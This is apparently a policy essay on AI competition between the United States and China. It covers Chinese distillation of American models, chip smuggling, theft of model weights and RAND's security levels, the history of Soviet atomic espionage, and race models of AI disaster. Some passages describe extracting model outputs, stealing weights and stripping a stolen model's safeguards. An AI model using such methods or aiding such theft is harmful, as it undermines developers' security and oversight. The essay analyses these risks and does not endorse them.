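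CNAS's stronger argument is that distillation saves Chinese developers computing power. They can use an American model to write training examples, clean up data and grade their own model's answers on difficult tasks. American data centres do this work, which frees scarce Chinese chips for other uses. Once one Chinese company has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model. But CNAS accepts that nobody can yet measure the overall effect. A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

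Chinese officials have long denied that China steals American technology. When DeepSeek published its work on R1 in *Nature* in 2025, it told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages it used for training could have contained text written by AI.

There is also a good case that China's progress is mainly home-grown. CNAS itself says that China has enough talent, energy and data to rival American developers. DeepSeek has published many of its methods for training models with less computing power, which outsiders can examine and reuse. Distilled answers are also of limited use to a company that cannot already build a strong model, just as stolen documents helped East Germany least in its most backward sectors.

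Some people in China think their industry depends on copying. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University quoted by CNAS, said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". If better American defences helped to delay Z.ai's next model, that is further evidence of this dependence. Without distillation, Chinese developers would probably still be near the frontier, but somewhat further behind than they are now.

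The American response has so far imposed few penalties. NSTM-4 promises to share information with companies and to "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable, but sets no penalties. A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would go further by giving the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible, requiring it to publish a list of them, and allowing the president to freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April 2026, but it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Just Security suggested that its supporters might attach it to the annual defence bill. As of September, the administration had not used its existing sanctions powers against the accused companies.

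### Smuggled chips

Smuggling lets a Chinese company use advanced processors without knowing how to make them, which avoids the obstacles the Gillis describe. But the company must pay for every chip, often at a high price, so smuggling does not save a trailing state money the way copying does. The company also remains dependent on its supplier.

American courts have established that chip smuggling takes place. In 2025 Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in a case that, according to the US Justice Department, involved at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. Estimates of the total are much larger and much less certain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS in 2025, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

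What counts as smuggling also depends on American policy. In December 2025, on the same day that prosecutors announced the Hao Global case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China.

Chips and distillation reinforce each other, because a developer needs chips to train a model on the answers it has collected. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore recommends that the government supplement NSTM-4 with measures that address this link.

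### Theft of weights

There is no publicly confirmed case of China stealing the weights of an American frontier model. The closest proven case is the theft of know-how by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The verdict does not show that any Chinese developer used the files to build a better model.

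A lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that weights are safe, since a capable spy would try to leave no trace. RAND's 2024 report on model weights set out five levels of security, according to the attackers each should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
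| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND considered the fifth level impossible at the time and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. That judgment is more than two years old, and companies have since strengthened their defences. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections meant to stop most criminals, but not a state programme aimed specifically at the company.

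The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that directs defence and intelligence officials to develop protections for frontier models with willing companies. The companies publish too little for outsiders to tell which of RAND's security levels each has reached, but the government probably would not have given that order if it thought the models were already secure against China.

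### What a stolen model lacks

Even with a perfect copy of an American model, China would have fewer chips to run it on. If the April 2025 estimate of computing power still held and each country devoted the same share of its computing power to the model, the United States could run five times as many copies. China would also have to adapt the model to its own mix of chips, which might run it less efficiently. A few copies would be enough for some purposes, such as looking for flaws in an enemy's software, but not for supplying a whole economy or army.

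Widening the lead makes theft more rewarding, because a stolen model stays better than anything the trailing power could build for longer. If China is seven months behind and both countries advance at the same speed, Chinese developers will match the stolen model with their own work in about seven months. By then American developers will be seven months ahead again. With a lead of 24 months, the upper end of Anthropic's target, a single theft would give China up to two years' use of a model better than its own.

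The thief could train the stolen model further and adapt it to new tasks, but building a successor takes a whole training pipeline: data, practice tasks, tests of whether a change has helped, and people who know how to use them. The weights do not show how the developer trained the original model.

AI could eventually weaken this protection. The Gillis argue that tacit knowledge is held by experienced people and their organizations. If a model can do much of an AI researcher's work, a thief who copies its weights also acquires some of that knowledge. According to CNAS, MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. A stolen model that could design its successor would be worth far more than a few months' advantage, although it would need many chips to run its experiments.

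## Did espionage cut short a stabilizing American atomic monopoly?

For four years after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, using a design largely copied from the Nagasaki bomb. If a large lead keeps the peace, the spies who supplied that design may have cut short a safe period, but only if they saved the Soviet Union a lot of time and the monopoly was restraining Stalin.

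### What the spies passed on

Spying achieved little at first. In October 1941 Soviet intelligence obtained the MAUD report, in which British physicists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that Moscow did nothing with it because the German army was approaching the capital and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation. Stalin approved a small research project only in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it.

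The most valuable information came later, from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team there, and Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest physicist, both reported that the simple gun design used in the Hiroshima bomb would not work with plutonium. That design fired one piece of uranium into another to start a chain reaction. Plutonium atoms sometimes split by themselves, which would start the reaction before the pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. A plutonium bomb therefore needs explosives all around the core to crush it inwards, a method called implosion.

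This warning mattered because plutonium was the faster route to a bomb. A reactor can make it from ordinary uranium, whereas the Soviet Union had none of the highly enriched uranium needed for a gun-type bomb until 1951. Kurchatov's team also had no plutonium to test, so it could not yet have discovered the problem itself. Los Alamos had worked on a plutonium gun before abandoning it in July 1944, and the warning probably spared the Soviet team similar wasted work.

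Historians differ on how complete the stolen designs were. Michael Gordin, who wrote *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), said in a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council that the spies' relevant material, about 1,000 pages, gave only the basic idea of implosion, without formulas or dimensions. Holloway thinks Fuchs supplied a fairly detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied that bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

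Even with Fuchs's detailed description, Soviet scientists still had a lot of work to do. In a 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books, Rudolf Peierls, a physicist on the wartime British project, noted that Khariton's team checked everything because it could not be sure the description was reliable. Beria set up separate laboratories to check the results again. Kurchatov was not allowed to tell most of his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising ideas at meetings and left them to do the research (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Many of them did not learn where the ideas had come from until the late 1980s.

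Some stolen information was misleading. In 1948 Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than an atomic one. Soviet officials gave these to one group of physicists but not to another, which included Andrei Sakharov. The American ideas never produced a workable bomb, and the hydrogen bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1953 used Sakharov's design.

### What held the Soviet project back

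Much of the information the Soviet Union needed to build a bomb was public. On 12 August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of its bomb project. Soviet officials translated the report and distributed it widely. Gordin thinks that this and other open sources covered most of the basics, such as which factories to build and the order of the processes. Hiroshima had also shown that a bomb would work.

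Uranium was harder to get, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough. According to Gordin, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had secured 97 percent of the world's known deposits. The Soviet Union found large deposits in eastern Germany in 1946 and mined them on a huge scale. By 1951 its atomic project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of whom were searching for uranium or mining it.

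The Soviet bomb program also benefited from luck. In May 1945 a Soviet mission in Germany found 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide. According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That reactor started in December 1946, and a larger one for making plutonium followed in June 1948.

How much time the spies saved is harder to judge. Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, puts it at "a year or two", citing Holloway's book. Holloway argues that the Soviet Union's excellent physicists could have built a bomb without stolen information, but more slowly. Gordin suggested in his talk, though only in passing, that it would not have taken them much longer. He gives more weight to the published information, the effort spent on checking stolen documents and the shortage of uranium. In *Contingencies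 of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), he says he avoids speculating about what might have happened.

The answer depends on whether the design or the plutonium would have been ready last without espionage. Suppose the Soviet Union could not have made enough plutonium before August 1949. If its physicists could have finished their own design by then, the spies saved no time. If they would have needed until August 1951, the spies saved two years. Fuchs also passed on information about separating uranium isotopes, but this did little for the first bomb, which used plutonium.

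Holloway's estimate seems reasonable, given how much the Soviet team did not know about plutonium. It implies that without spying the monopoly would have lasted five or six years instead of four.

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union know-how, so his spying was more like stealing an AI lab's training methods than stealing a finished model. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, much as someone who stole training methods would still need chips and engineers. A stolen model would be useful sooner than stolen methods, but it would become outdated much faster than a bomb design.

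### Why the forecasts were wrong

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces what American intelligence analysts expected:

| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most likely mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest |
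| 24 August 1949 | The same as in July 1948 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days after the last of these forecasts. British intelligence had come closer by predicting January 1951. Groves had settled on an estimate of 20 years, partly because he thought Soviet industry was too weak to build a bomb sooner. Some of the physicists who had built the American bomb expected a Soviet one much earlier than that. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning American chemist, told Congress in 1945 that it might take two and a half years.

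Spying explains only part of the CIA's error. Holloway estimates that without it, the Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. That is still two to three years before the date the CIA thought most likely.

The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the country had very little, and discounted better evidence. From early 1947 an informant reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium this pure is useful for extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of it. The analysts still concluded that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore to use all the calcium.

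The CIA was right that the Soviet project was in difficulty. Its July 1948 estimate, available on Atomic Archive as *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reports that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in summer 1947. But Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947, so although the test of August 1949 was about two years late, it still came almost four years earlier than Washington had expected.

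Gordin thinks governments can control nuclear weapons better by controlling uranium than by keeping secrets. Frank von Hippel, a nuclear physicist who reviewed Gordin's book for American Scientist (2010), disagrees because uranium is found almost everywhere, even in seawater. The Soviet case partly supports both views. A shortage of ore slowed the project, but the Soviet Union found enough once it made the search a priority.

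### How much power the monopoly gave the United States

The American arsenal was tiny for most of the monopoly:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | About 170 |
| 1950 | About 300 |
| 1951 | About 435 |
| 1952 | About 830 |

The figures up to 1948 come from *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), by the historian David Alan Rosenberg. Those for 1949, 1951 and 1952 come from the historian Barton Bernstein's contribution to the symposium by Schweber and colleagues. The figure for 1950 comes from records that the US government later declassified.

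Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have used. According to Rosenberg, none of the 50 bombs in the 1948 stockpile was assembled, and it took 39 people more than two days to put one together. The air force had about 30 bombers that could carry them, all based in New Mexico. In May 1949 an American military committee studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

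Meanwhile, the Soviet army could threaten Western Europe. Western governments credited it with 175 divisions, far more than they had themselves. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later argued in *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982) that this count was misleading, because many divisions were well below strength and many soldiers were busy with tasks such as dismantling German railways. According to later Soviet figures, the armed forces shrank from more than 11 million people in 1945 to fewer than 3 million in 1948. But American planners could not be sure how weak the Soviet army was, and Bernstein says they usually expected a long war in Europe that atomic bombs would not decide.

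The monopoly therefore falls short of preponderance. Monteiro classes the system of 1945 to 1949 as either bipolar or unbalanced multipolar. Holloway describes a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory that supports him. It found that the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have been enough to win a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957 the United States had about 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

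### Soviet behaviour during the monopoly

Stalin took several risks while only the United States had the bomb. He kept troops in northern Iran after the agreed deadline of March 1946, backed the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blocked the land routes to West Berlin that June. He backed down in two of these cases, withdrawing his troops from Iran by May 1946 and ending the blockade of Berlin in May 1949.

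It is hard to credit the bomb with the Soviet retreat in either Iran or Berlin. In Iran, Stalin faced American pressure at the United Nations, but Iran had also promised him an oil agreement. Truman later claimed to have sent him an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The Berlin blockade failed because American and British aircraft kept the city supplied. The United States sent bombers to Britain in July 1948, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Bernstein notes that Truman refused to endorse planning for the use of atomic bombs in the crisis.

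The bomb may still have limited how far Stalin was willing to go. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin, and Stalin never attacked Western Europe. Bernstein doubts that the monopoly restrained him, because he thinks Stalin had no real intention of expanding by military force. Peierls reports that none of the Soviet documents Holloway saw mentioned plans for an unprovoked invasion, but Stalin did not put all his plans on paper. His country was also exhausted by a war that had killed 26 or 27 million of its people, so he would have had good reason to avoid another one even if the United States had had no bomb.

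The monopoly had a much clearer effect on Soviet arms. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria had asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Stalin also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet aircraft. In September 1945 the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had warned Truman that keeping the bomb from the Soviet Union would almost certainly cause a secret and desperate arms race.

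Stalin thought another world war was likely in 20 or 30 years, after Germany and Japan had recovered, but he was not expecting an American attack. Holloway argues that Stalin's immediate fear was that Washington would use the bomb to dictate the peace terms. He took a tough line so that nobody would think the bomb had frightened him. He also suspected that the American plan for international control was a way to make the monopoly permanent. The monopoly may therefore have made him less willing to compromise, even though it also made him more careful about starting a war.

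Soviet scientists saw their bomb as a way to make the world safer. Sakharov wrote in 1988 that he and his colleagues had considered their work necessary to create a balance. They had reason to justify what they had done, and most recorded such views only after Stalin's death. But Gordin finds the same argument in so many of their accounts that it probably reflects what they believed. They also knew that the United States had bombed a country that could not retaliate in kind.

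### Talk of preventive war

A leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to use it before then. Some Americans suggested attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but von Hippel says Truman never pursued the idea seriously, because an attack would have started a major war.

American weakness probably helped to keep the peace. With 13 unassembled bombs in 1947, Truman could not have destroyed the Soviet bomb project and the Soviet army, and he did not know where all the important sites were. The CIA also mistakenly expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953, so Washington had little reason to risk a war in 1949, and it learned of the Soviet test too late to prevent it.

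### What changed after August 1949

The Soviet government wanted to keep its bomb secret to avoid provoking an American build-up. But on 3 September an American aircraft detected radioactive debris from the test, and Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. The United States was already expanding its arsenal, which had more than tripled over the previous year.

The test most clearly affected work on the hydrogen bomb. American scientists had discussed such a weapon since 1942, and most of those advising the government opposed a crash programme. Gordin thinks the Soviet test gave supporters of the programme, such as the physicist Edward Teller, the argument they needed. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would go ahead. Soviet physicists had recommended building a hydrogen bomb in summer 1949, but Beria did nothing until he heard Truman's announcement. Stalin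 then signed orders for a Soviet programme within a month.

The discovery of the spying made matters worse. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and his arrest became public a few days after Truman's decision. The following week, Senator Joseph McCarthy began his campaign against alleged communists in the State Department. In the public argument that followed, people cited Fuchs as proof that traitors had given Stalin the bomb.

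In April 1950 a group of American officials completed NSC 68, a report calling for a huge increase in military spending. Burr lists the Soviet bomb among the report's causes. Truman did not adopt the programme until North Korea's invasion of South Korea that June made it politically possible. The military budget then roughly tripled.

### Did the bomb persuade Stalin to support the Korean War?

Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, needed Stalin's approval to invade the South. Citing the Russian historian Evgueni Bajanov, Burr says the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to give it. Gordin also thinks the bomb was probably a major motive, though he warns the evidence is incomplete without North Korean archives. Bajanov gives several reasons for Stalin's change of mind, including the communist victory in China and a belief that the United States was unwilling to fight in Asia.

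The best direct evidence is a Soviet account of Stalin's talks with Kim in April 1950, which the historian Kathryn Weathersby discusses in *Should We Fear This?* (2002). According to the account, Stalin told Kim that Americans were less inclined to intervene now that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

The bomb probably made Stalin more confident, but the timing suggests that developments in Asia persuaded him to support Kim's attack on South Korea. On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership rejected Kim's request to attack. Stalin changed his mind the following January. In between, Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic of China, and the American secretary of state described a line of defence in the Pacific that left out South Korea.

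The United States still had an enormous nuclear lead when the Korean War began. It had about 300 bombs in 1950, while the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951. This lead did not stop Stalin from approving the invasion. Nor did it stop China, which had no nuclear weapons, from sending its army against American troops in October 1950. It may be part of why Stalin kept his own ground forces out of the fighting.

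### What a longer monopoly could have changed

Without the spies, the Soviet Union would probably have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. Truman would then have had no news of a Soviet test when he decided whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. He might have delayed or rejected the crash programme whose launch prompted Beria to start a Soviet one. This would probably only have postponed the hydrogen bomb. Gordin thinks the Soviet Union would almost certainly have built one even if the United States had not.

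Stalin would also have had no bomb when he decided whether to support Kim Il Sung's invasion of South Korea. He might have refused Kim again, or waited until the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. But Mao would still have won in China, and the United States would still have seemed uninterested in Korea, so Stalin might have agreed anyway.

If the Korean War had still begun when it did, a longer American monopoly could have made it more destructive. Truman and Eisenhower both considered using atomic bombs in Korea. They would have had less reason to fear retaliation if the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, though they had other reasons for restraint, including Truman's reluctance to use the bomb only against Asian populations.

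The extra years would also have increased the temptation to fight a preventive war. By 1951 the United States had about 435 bombs, up from 13 in 1947, so an attack could have done much more damage.

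## Would theft that evens out US and Chinese AI make war less likely?

From the 1950s to the end of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other with nuclear weapons but never fought a major war. Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer thought a large part of the reason was that there were only two great powers, which they considered safer than several. Mearsheimer thought two powers were safest when they were about equal. If they are right, theft that brought China's AI level with America's might make war less likely, provided that stolen parity has the same effect as parity a country builds for itself.

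### The case for two equal powers

With two great powers, each knows which state threatens it. Waltz first made this argument in 1964, developed it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and restated it in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). A loss for one power looks like a gain for the other, so both react quickly to anything that might upset the balance. When North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, President Truman could not treat Korea as a faraway country of no concern, as the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain had treated Czechoslovakia in 1938. With five great powers, each may wait for another to deal with a threat, and an aggressor can hope that the rest will not unite. Two rivals may overreact, but Waltz thought this less dangerous than miscalculation because, at worst, overreaction wastes money on arms and leads to limited wars.

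He also thought that two dominant powers could control their allies. In 1914 Germany could not afford to lose Austria-Hungary, so it had to follow it into war. In 1956 the United States opposed Britain and France over Suez and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, because it could hold off the Soviet Union without them. Dominant powers rely mainly on their own arms and economies, which are easier for them to control than an alliance.

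Mearsheimer (1990) adds in *Back to the Future* that two great powers form only one pair that might go to war, while five form ten. He also argues that inequality between great powers invites war, because the stronger one can bully the weaker. But he sets aside the case Wohlforth considers safest, in which one state is so strong that nobody can challenge it. The two theories therefore don't conflict about overwhelming leads, and both imply that a moderate lead is more dangerous. By either theory, theft that cut an overwhelming American lead to a moderate one would make war more likely.

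There is little evidence for this. Mearsheimer admits that his argument rests mainly on deduction, since Europe always had several great powers before 1945 and so offers little to compare. Waltz found it hard to believe that having two powers explained the long peace by itself, and he credited nuclear weapons with much of it.

### The case for more than two

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, reached the opposite conclusion in the same year as Waltz's first article. They expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of great powers grew, because an opponent on one issue may then be an ally on the next. With only two great powers, every dispute sets the same sides against each other.

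Deutsch and Singer's other argument is that two great powers would find it harder to sustain an arms race if they also had to watch several others. A state with one rival can give it all its attention. If there are five great powers, each can give each of the others only 25 percent on average, and if there are eleven, only 10 percent. Waltz replied that governments with divided attention make more mistakes.

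Deutsch and Singer thought a system of many powers was more stable than a tight division into two blocs, though they did not expect it to last forever. They hoped a gradual move towards more powers would gain time, as long as governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons. So they would have had little reason to welcome a more equal world in which many states got the most dangerous technology.

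*Bipolarity and War* (Wayman 1984) found support for both sides in data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965. When two states held most of the power, the wars that broke out were smaller. When alliances formed two hostile blocs, war was more likely, though only in the twentieth century. The two conditions can occur separately, as in 1914, when power was spread among several states but alliances had formed two blocs, the worst combination in Wayman's account. The theft of an AI model might make power more equal, but it would not loosen the blocs, and a coalition like the one Amodei proposes would tighten them.

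### What the Cold War shows

Europe was far more peaceful after 1945 than before. Mearsheimer counts only two minor conflicts there, in Hungary and Cyprus, with no more than 15,000 deaths between them, compared with some 50 million Europeans killed in the two world wars. But the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, which one or both superpowers fought or supplied, killed several million people. Waltz counted these "limited wars" as the lesser evil. Wayman credits the superpowers with keeping their own troops from fighting each other, but Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea, and both governments kept quiet about it so that the war would not spread.

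The timing of Cold War crises only partly supports the idea that parity keeps the peace. The most dangerous ones, over Berlin and Cuba, came while the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, with about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union by 1962. Mearsheimer notes that there were no East–West crises in Europe after 1963, but the Soviet Union did not reach rough nuclear parity until about 1970. Europe may have become calmer because the two sides had accepted the division of Berlin and Germany. After reaching parity, the Soviet Union also took more risks outside Europe, in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan.

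The Cuban missile crisis also shows that trying to reach parity can be dangerous. Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba partly to offset the American lead, and the United States discovered them before all of them were ready. He ended the crisis by taking them home under American aerial surveillance. After an AI theft, China could not offer similar proof that it had given up what it stole, because nobody can verify that a government has deleted every copy of a file. But Washington would have less reason to strike quickly, since the theft would already be complete.

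### When theft removes a reason for war, and when it adds one

Waltz and Mearsheimer look mainly at how much power each side has. Under Powell's rule, the risk of war depends on whether the trailing side's chance of winning differs from its share of the prize by more than the cost of war. The table assumes a cost of 0.1 for each side and a theft that raises the trailing side's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.5.

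| Situation | Trailing side's chance of winning | Its share of the prize | Trailing side: war / peace | Leader: war / peace | Who gains by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old settlement, before theft | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 | The leader |
| Old settlement, after theft | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.5 | Neither |
| Rewritten settlement, before theft | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.8 | Neither |
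| Rewritten settlement, after theft | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.8 | The trailing side |

In the first two rows, China has lost power but still holds half of what is at stake, and theft removes America's reason to attack. In the last two, China has accepted a smaller share, and the same theft gives China a reason to fight. In Powell's 1996 model, a mismatch of 0.3 in either direction produces a 21 percent chance of war.

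A small theft matters less. Under the old settlement, the United States would have a reason to attack until China's chance of winning reached 0.4. Under the rewritten settlement, that chance could rise to 0.3 without giving China a reason to fight.

The timing of a theft therefore matters as much as its size. The more democracies used their lead to change the settlement, as they do in Anthropic's favourable scenario, the more dangerous a later theft would become. The Soviet Union got the bomb before any such change, since by 1949 the United States had not used its monopoly to push Stalin's army out of Eastern Europe. America's current lead of four to eight months has probably not changed China's chances in a war by anything like 0.3, nor has China given up much because of it. A single theft today would probably neither raise nor lower the risk of war much.

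In the last row, the leader could still prevent a war by raising the trailing side's share to 0.4, but it would do so only if it knew that the trailing side had caught up.

### How stolen parity differs from the Cold War kind

China would have good reason to hide what it stole. Suppose theft has secretly raised its chance of winning a war to 0.5, while the United States still believes it is 0.2. Under the old settlement, American leaders would expect a payoff of 0.7 from war when the actual payoff would be 0.4, so the theft would not deter them. Under the rewritten settlement, China might demand a larger share and the United States might dismiss the demand as a bluff. China could reveal the theft, but that would help the United States find and close the leak.

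In 1949, radioactive debris revealed the first Soviet nuclear test within days. A stolen model leaves no such trace if an intelligence agency keeps it to itself. Mearsheimer thinks nuclear weapons helped keep the peace partly by making it easier for states to judge each other's strength. Secret AI models would make this harder. Governments could also suspect thefts that never happened. In the AI race games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events, so officials who have played such games may come to expect it.

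Parity gained by theft may also be brief. Suppose the two countries are competing for a prize that yields 1 in each of ten periods, and a war reduces each side's return by 0.1 in every period. Theft raises China's chance of winning to 0.5 for one period, after which a new American model returns it to 0.2. Fighting now would give China an expected 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, or 4.0 in total. If China waits, the United States could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period from a later war, so it cannot credibly promise China more than 0.3. Even if China received the whole prize in the first period, peace would bring it only 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so it would do better to fight while the two sides were level.

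This motive disappears if the theft raises China's chance only to 0.45, or if China expects to steal the next model too. A real army would also need more than a few months to turn a better model into better odds, so the example probably exaggerates the danger. But it does show that parity is less reassuring when one side knows it will soon fall behind.

With too few chips to run many copies of a stolen model, China could more easily use it to find flaws in American software than to fix flaws across its own economy. Theft could therefore help China more with attack than with defence, but Waltz expected technology to reduce the chance of war when it makes defence and deterrence easier. If a model could help find missile submarines, and both countries had the sensors to use it, equal access would expose both nuclear deterrents and give each side a reason to strike first.

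Theft also wouldn't make either country self-reliant. China would depend on its rival for new models. The United States would depend more on Taiwan, because if both countries had the same models, its main remaining advantage would be its chips, most of which come from Taiwanese factories. The United States could discipline Britain and France in 1956 because it could manage without them. It could not easily manage without Taiwan, so its position would be closer to Germany's in 1914.

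Finally, a model that China can steal may also reach Russia, North Korea or a criminal group, through their own theft or from China. If power still depended mostly on factories, armies and territory, a copy would not make any of them a great power, but it would not make China equal to the United States either. If AI became the main source of power, theft might make the two countries equal, but further copying could soon end the two-power world that was supposed to keep the peace.

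### Is a close race more likely to end in an accident?

Two countries that never fight could still build an AI system that neither can control. Researchers have modeled this danger as a race in which a competitor can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think race models suit technology competition between states better than models of states dividing a prize, because the winner may gain power very suddenly. These models estimate the chance of a technological disaster, not the chance of war.

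Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

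If everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the second team can win only by cutting its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. The leader can be just careful enough to make this not worth doing. Its safety level works out as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is then:

| Leader's advantage in capability | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
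|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

In this model, theft that halves a lead of 0.5 between bitter enemies raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 75 percent. However, halving the enmity lowers the risk as much as doubling the lead. A policy that widens the lead but makes the rivalry more bitter can therefore increase the risk. If the lead grows from 0.25 to 0.4 while the enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk rises from 50 to 60 percent.

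Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both teams know everything. A spy who only reports how far ahead the leader is could therefore make a disaster more likely.

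This result depends on their assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part, and use a number, *m*, for how decisive a small lead is. If one state's performance is 0.5 ahead, it wins 62 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 99 percent when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk only when the race is highly decisive, because states that discover they are close then cut their precautions drastically. Otherwise it tends to lower the risk, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

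They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's conduct affects overall safety more. In Armstrong's model, only the winner builds anything. After a theft of weights, two governments have the same powerful model, and the thief can remove its safeguards. Theft may therefore add to the danger even if it doesn't change how carefully the leader behaves.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state will use a technology before it has learned how to make it safe. The state that is behind waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. Stealing a model would remove its reason to wait. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this work found that a larger gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. So theft that narrows the gap could increase the risk between moderately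 hostile rivals and reduce it between very hostile ones.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that being behind encourages risk-taking. People in the experiment chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. If governments behave the same way, a wide American lead would make China less careful. But the participants had no advisers, no laws and no country to protect, so this evidence is only suggestive.

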